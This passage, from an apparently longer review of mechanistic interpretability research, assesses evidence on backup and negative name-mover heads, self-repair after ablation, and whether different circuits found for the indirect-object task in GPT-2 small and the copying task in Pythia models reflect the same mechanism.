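*Every Ablation Is a Dose* refers to the semblance of self-repair in its subtitle because it argues that nothing in the model reacts to the damage. In its account, the slope already exists in the intact model, and an ablation moves the name movers to another point on the line. Researchers who see only the two ends of the line mistake the difference between them for a response.

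Mean ablation of head 9.6 or 9.9 corresponds to a dose of about 0 on average, but the dose varies between sentences. It falls outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the pairs for 9.6 and 8% for 9.9. This variation could explain some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

The argument is convincing for 10.7, where the slope is large and the mechanism is known. It also fits the finding that backup heads avoid whatever name the name movers have copied, because they do this in the intact model too. Ahmad and colleagues found further support in the weights. Heads with steeper slopes tend to have query weights that line up better with what the name movers write (a rank correlation of 0.82), while key and value weights show no such relation, so the name movers evidently influence where the later heads attend.

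The case is weaker for the backups because their slopes are small. Head 10.7 accounts for 71% of the total slope of the seven heads that follow the line, but in the knockout by McDougall and colleagues, 10.7 and 11.10 together supplied only 39% of the compensation. The two studies measure contributions differently, so the percentages need not match, but the backups seem to do more after a knockout than expected from their slopes.

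The design of the test could explain this. Even at a dose of 0, the name movers write a mixture of "Mary" and "John". If a backup responds to a signal that any name has been written, that signal is present at every dose from 1 to −1, so the test would miss the response. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out heads that become active only under ablation.

Their result for the earlier heads is also not robust. Without the measurements at the normal dose, head 8.10 has a significant slope even though it comes before the name movers, and two of the later heads no longer have one. The study also does not establish how much normalisation contributes. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explains at most 4.5% of the response, but they measured this in larger models and note that the limit does not apply when an experiment deletes a component.

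### What can "backup" mean?

Neither of two possible descriptions of a backup fits all eight heads that Wang and colleagues put in this class. One is a head that does nothing for the task until the name movers fail. The other is a head that always contributes, or would, but whose contribution the name movers partly suppress.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot be responding to the knockout. They share a layer with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and heads in one layer work in parallel, so neither receives a name mover's output and their own output stays the same. Ahmad and colleagues left both heads out of their test for this reason. The heads' measured effect on the logits can still change, through the final normalisation or the later MLPs. But Wang and colleagues chose the backups by the size of their effect after the knockout, not by how much it had grown, so a head could qualify without changing. Head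 9.0 resembles a name mover even in the intact model and may simply be a weak one.

Heads 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9 fit the second description because all four have the negative slope it requires, although the slope for 10.10 is only about two and a half times its standard error. Head 11.6 has a steeper slope than two of these heads, so on this evidence it would also count as a backup.

Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no clear slope, so they are the best remaining candidates for heads that become active only after damage. But Wang and colleagues found that both already behave like weak name movers before the knockout. And when Ahmad and colleagues repeated their analysis with a different reference for the replaced outputs, all ten later heads had significant slopes, including these two. No study has shown that any named head on the manual list is idle in the intact model and becomes active only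 when the name movers fail.

The other studies do not help to choose between the eight backup heads, because McDougall and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda describe the backups as a group without naming any in their text, and McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers. The evidence for the two negative heads is much stronger. McDougall and colleagues tested both by name, and Ahmad and colleagues used a different method to confirm that they depend on the name movers.

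## Can different lists of components pass the same test?

Different lists of components can pass the same test, and for IOI in GPT-2 small the lists can differ a great deal. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits of more than 1,100 edges each that both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt but share only 96 edges. A new list of components therefore doesn't automatically contradict an old one. Whether it does depends on why the lists differ. The model may have redundant routes, the search may be noisy, or the test may be too easy to pass.

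### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose the information that John is the repeated name can reach the output by two separate routes, A and B. One list contains only the components of A and the other only those of B. How the lists score depends on how the model combines the routes:

| Routes left intact | Logit difference if one route is enough | Logit difference if the routes add up |
|---|---|---|
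| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | 2 |
| B only | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either route A or route B is enough to perform the task, the list for each route is sufficient but not necessary, because B still performs the task when A is removed, and vice versa. A better search would not settle which list is right. Wang and colleagues introduced the completeness criterion to deal with this kind of redundancy.

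If the effects of the two routes add, each list recovers only half of the logit difference. Both lists would still pass a test that only checks which name has the higher logit, since a difference of 2 is above zero. This threshold is too low, and a stricter test would require both routes.

Sampling noise can also change the list, even if the model has no redundancy. Suppose a search keeps every edge with an effect above 0.10, and one edge has a true effect of 0.11. With few prompts, the estimate might be 0.13 in one run and 0.08 in the next, so the search would keep the edge the first time and drop it the second. Using more prompts would fix this, but it would not remove differences caused by a second route through the model.

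### How Chen and colleagues found a second circuit

They started from DiscoGP, a search method that gives every edge a trainable probability of staying in the circuit. Their addition is a penalty for reusing edges from circuits that earlier runs found:

$$\text{loss} = F + aS + bC + cO$$

$F$ favours accurate circuits, and $S$ favours circuits with few edges. $C$ favours circuits whose removal stops the rest of the model from doing the task, and $O$ is the new penalty. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight the last three terms. The test sets every edge outside the circuit to zero and counts a prompt as correct if the IO name gets a higher probability than the subject's name.

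| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of all the edges that appear in either one. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the circuits share about twice as many as expected by chance despite the penalty, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%.

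The last row of the table also doesn't fit the simple two-route explanation. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. A complete alternative route should have kept working. Either both circuits need some of the 96 shared edges, or the other edges in the model override the effect of what remains of the second circuit. Each circuit is sufficient in isolation, but this result isn't evidence that the model can do without either.

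Over 20 runs with the penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But requiring an edge to appear in all 20 runs is a strict test, because an edge that each run keeps with a probability of 0.9 has only a 12% chance of passing it. The 11 shared edges look a lot like a core, since circuits this sparse would share no edges by chance and these 11 reach over 90% accuracy on their own.

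The two circuits look much more alike in their components than in their wiring. Their nodes overlap by 64.2%, but each circuit uses roughly 70% of the nodes, so random selections of the same size would overlap by about 54%. The experiment therefore shows that many wirings can pass the test, but it provides little evidence about whether a list as short as the manual circuit's 26 heads is unique.

### Three edges through a negative head

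Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three edges from the 11 shared ones. The edges run from the input to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. When the researchers set everything else to zero, the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

This is odd, because 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit of the correct name. The likely explanation is that nothing in this circuit feeds the head's queries or keys, so it spreads its attention evenly across positions. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" about twice as much. In the full model, 10.7 attends mainly to "Mary", so the three-edge circuit passes the test by a method that GPT-2 small doesn't appear to use.

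When the researchers barred the search from using these three edges, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They did find accurate circuits without these edges when they searched ABBA and BABA prompts separately, and they conclude that no component is indispensable. But the task is easier when every prompt has the same name order. The answer to an ABBA prompt is always the first name, so a circuit could succeed without detecting that a name repeats.

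They also cut the three edges in the otherwise intact model. Cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain as redundancy within the circuit, because the edges form a single chain that the first cut already breaks, so the second cut must lower accuracy in some other way.

### Does a stricter objective bring the lists together?

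Edge pruning gave much more consistent circuits when the objective was to match GPT-2 small's whole output:

| Training objective | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the right name | 6.4% | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |
| Match the full output (KL divergence) | 34.0% | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |

Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring only the right name, which gives the search more freedom. But some remains even with KL divergence, which ACDC uses. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges, about half that number, appeared in every circuit.

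They also offer a proof that pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap exist. The proof assumes that the edges' contributions to the logits add together. If the possible sets of edges sufficiently outnumber the distinguishable outputs, two sets with little overlap must produce nearly the same output. Both sets could still fail the task, so to show that they are accurate, the proof also assumes that the circuits' logits are already close to the full model's.

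The experiments are better evidence, and similar results had already been found in much smaller networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues enumerated every candidate explanation in toy networks and found several circuits for the same behaviour.

### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied copying in five Pythia models, not IOI in GPT-2 small. In their task, the model sees a random sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must predict D. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and took three samples for each of these five conditions. Running ACDC on each sample in each model gave 75 circuits.

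| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap, same band but new sample | 0.589 | 0.385 |
| Edge overlap, different bands | 0.557 | 0.366 |
| Accuracy gained on a circuit's own band | 0.304 | 0.756 |
| Accuracy gained on other bands | 0.282 | 0.733 |

The first two rows show that most of the variation is not due to word frequency, because drawing a new sample from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as changing the band does. But a new sample hardly affects performance, since a circuit's accuracy on another sample from its band was 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample.

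For the last two rows, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added edges they classed as specific to one band. The added edges helped other bands nearly as much as their own. But the gains equal the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit, so the additions seem to include everything outside the common set, not just edges unique to one band, which makes the good transfer less surprising. A clearer result is that in the four larger models, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap.

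The strict intersection does far worse. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. This is another reason not to conclude from the tiny intersection of 20 IOI circuits that they have little in common, since a majority vote can find a shared core that a strict intersection misses.

The result also depends on whether the test keeps individual edges or whole components. If it keeps every outgoing edge of each component in the common set, that set's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rises from about 0.12 to about 0.97. Tests of a list of heads normally keep all of these edges, so two lists may both pass because of edges that neither search selected.

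A loose threshold does not seem to explain the findings. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but how well the added edges transferred changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their tests detected the difference, so the tests can find separate mechanisms at least when the separation is clear.

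The evidence from swapping activations is less decisive. In the four larger models, replacing the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band made the output follow the other prompt at least 94% of the time. This shows that the answer arrives in a compatible form, but two different ways of finding the answer could still produce that form.

The two studies, which share an author, Jingcheng Niu, both find that a search returns one of many sets of edges that work. Chen and colleagues treat sets with little overlap as competing mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues count two circuits as one mechanism if they behave alike across conditions. The second standard seems better for deciding whether a new list is a new finding, because different edges can carry the same information.

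But the copying result can't be applied directly to IOI, because the copying circuits overlapped by at least a third on average and nobody had tried to minimize their overlap. A fairer comparison would run the two IOI circuits with 4.1% overlap on sentences in which the position and token signals conflict. If their predictions differed, that would be evidence of two mechanisms.

### Circuits from one kind of sentence

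A drop in a circuit's performance on another kind of sentence is stronger evidence of a functional difference than low overlap between circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports many such comparisons for GPT-2 small. The scores below are for circuits with 5% of the edges, found either with EAP-IG or by ablating each edge directly. A score of 1 matches the full model.

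| Prompts used for the search | Prompts used for the test | EAP-IG | Direct ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| ABBA | BABA | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BABA | BABA | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| BABA | ABBA | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Names | Names | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Names | Letters | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Letters | Letters | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Letters | Names | 0.60 | 0.65 |

(The letter prompts replace Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y".)

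The BABA circuit works about as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit does, but the ABBA circuit does much worse on BABA prompts. Perhaps the ABBA search found a partial solution that relies on the answer coming first. These results are better evidence than the −0.12 that another ABBA circuit scored on its own prompts, because that circuit came from plain EAP. According to the study, plain EAP produces circuits too weak to support conclusions about mechanisms.

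When letters replace the names, the circuit found on each kind of prompt falls short on the other, and the two circuits' edges overlap by only 30%. Circuits found on two halves of the same kind of prompt overlap by 58%, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the low overlap. Of the seven pairs of IOI variants tested in GPT-2 small, only this one failed in both directions, while the other six transferred in one. The study counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts. This threshold doesn't account for variation from the choice of prompts used in the search.

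A list of components can also pass a test while combining two mechanisms, because averaging over different prompts can hide the difference between them. EAP-IG, run on an equal mixture of IOI and a sequence-copying task, found a single circuit that scored 0.63 on each task. The copying circuit alone scored −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit alone scored 0.24 on copying. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 39% were also in the IOI circuit but not the copying circuit, and 32% were in the copying circuit but not the IOI circuit.

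*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, so shared heads are not conclusive evidence either. It also found that circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task.

### When both names repeat

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found a case where the list of heads stays the same but the account of what they do has to change. They added "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of an IOI sentence, so that both names repeat. Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences on the full model but not on the circuit. In Wang and colleagues' account, the circuit rules out every repeated name. That would leave no name to give here, but GPT-2 small still prefers Mary about 89% of the time. Another version mentions Mary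 a third time.

| | Original sentence | Mary twice | Mary three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Manual circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Circuit as a share of the model | 90% | 129% | 259% |
| Expanded circuit's logit difference | — | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Expanded circuit as a share of the model | — | 77% | 79% |

The manual circuit scores too high because the test replaces the information about Mary's repetition with an average but leaves the information about John's intact. The input to the heads that detect repetition therefore effectively identifies the name to reject. Nainani and colleagues traced this effect through heads 3.0, 5.5, 5.9 and 8.6. In the full model, 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", while in the isolated circuit it attends much more to "John".

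To get closer to the full model, Nainani and colleagues restored ten edges from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 and the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The third "Mary" required another ten. The circuit grew from 110 edges to 120 and then 130, but its 26 heads stayed the same.

Some of this reuse was built in, because the expanded circuits started from the manual circuit. But when path patching was repeated on the new sentences, the same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. The expanded circuits still miss more than a fifth of the model's logit difference, so other components may contribute.

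The added edges make the model's choice harder because they let the circuit suppress Mary as well as John. In the full model, heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to the second "John", which helps explain why that model usually answers correctly. Head 2.2 also seems to influence the choice. It attends more to whichever name comes first, and both the full model and the expanded circuit do better when that name is Mary.
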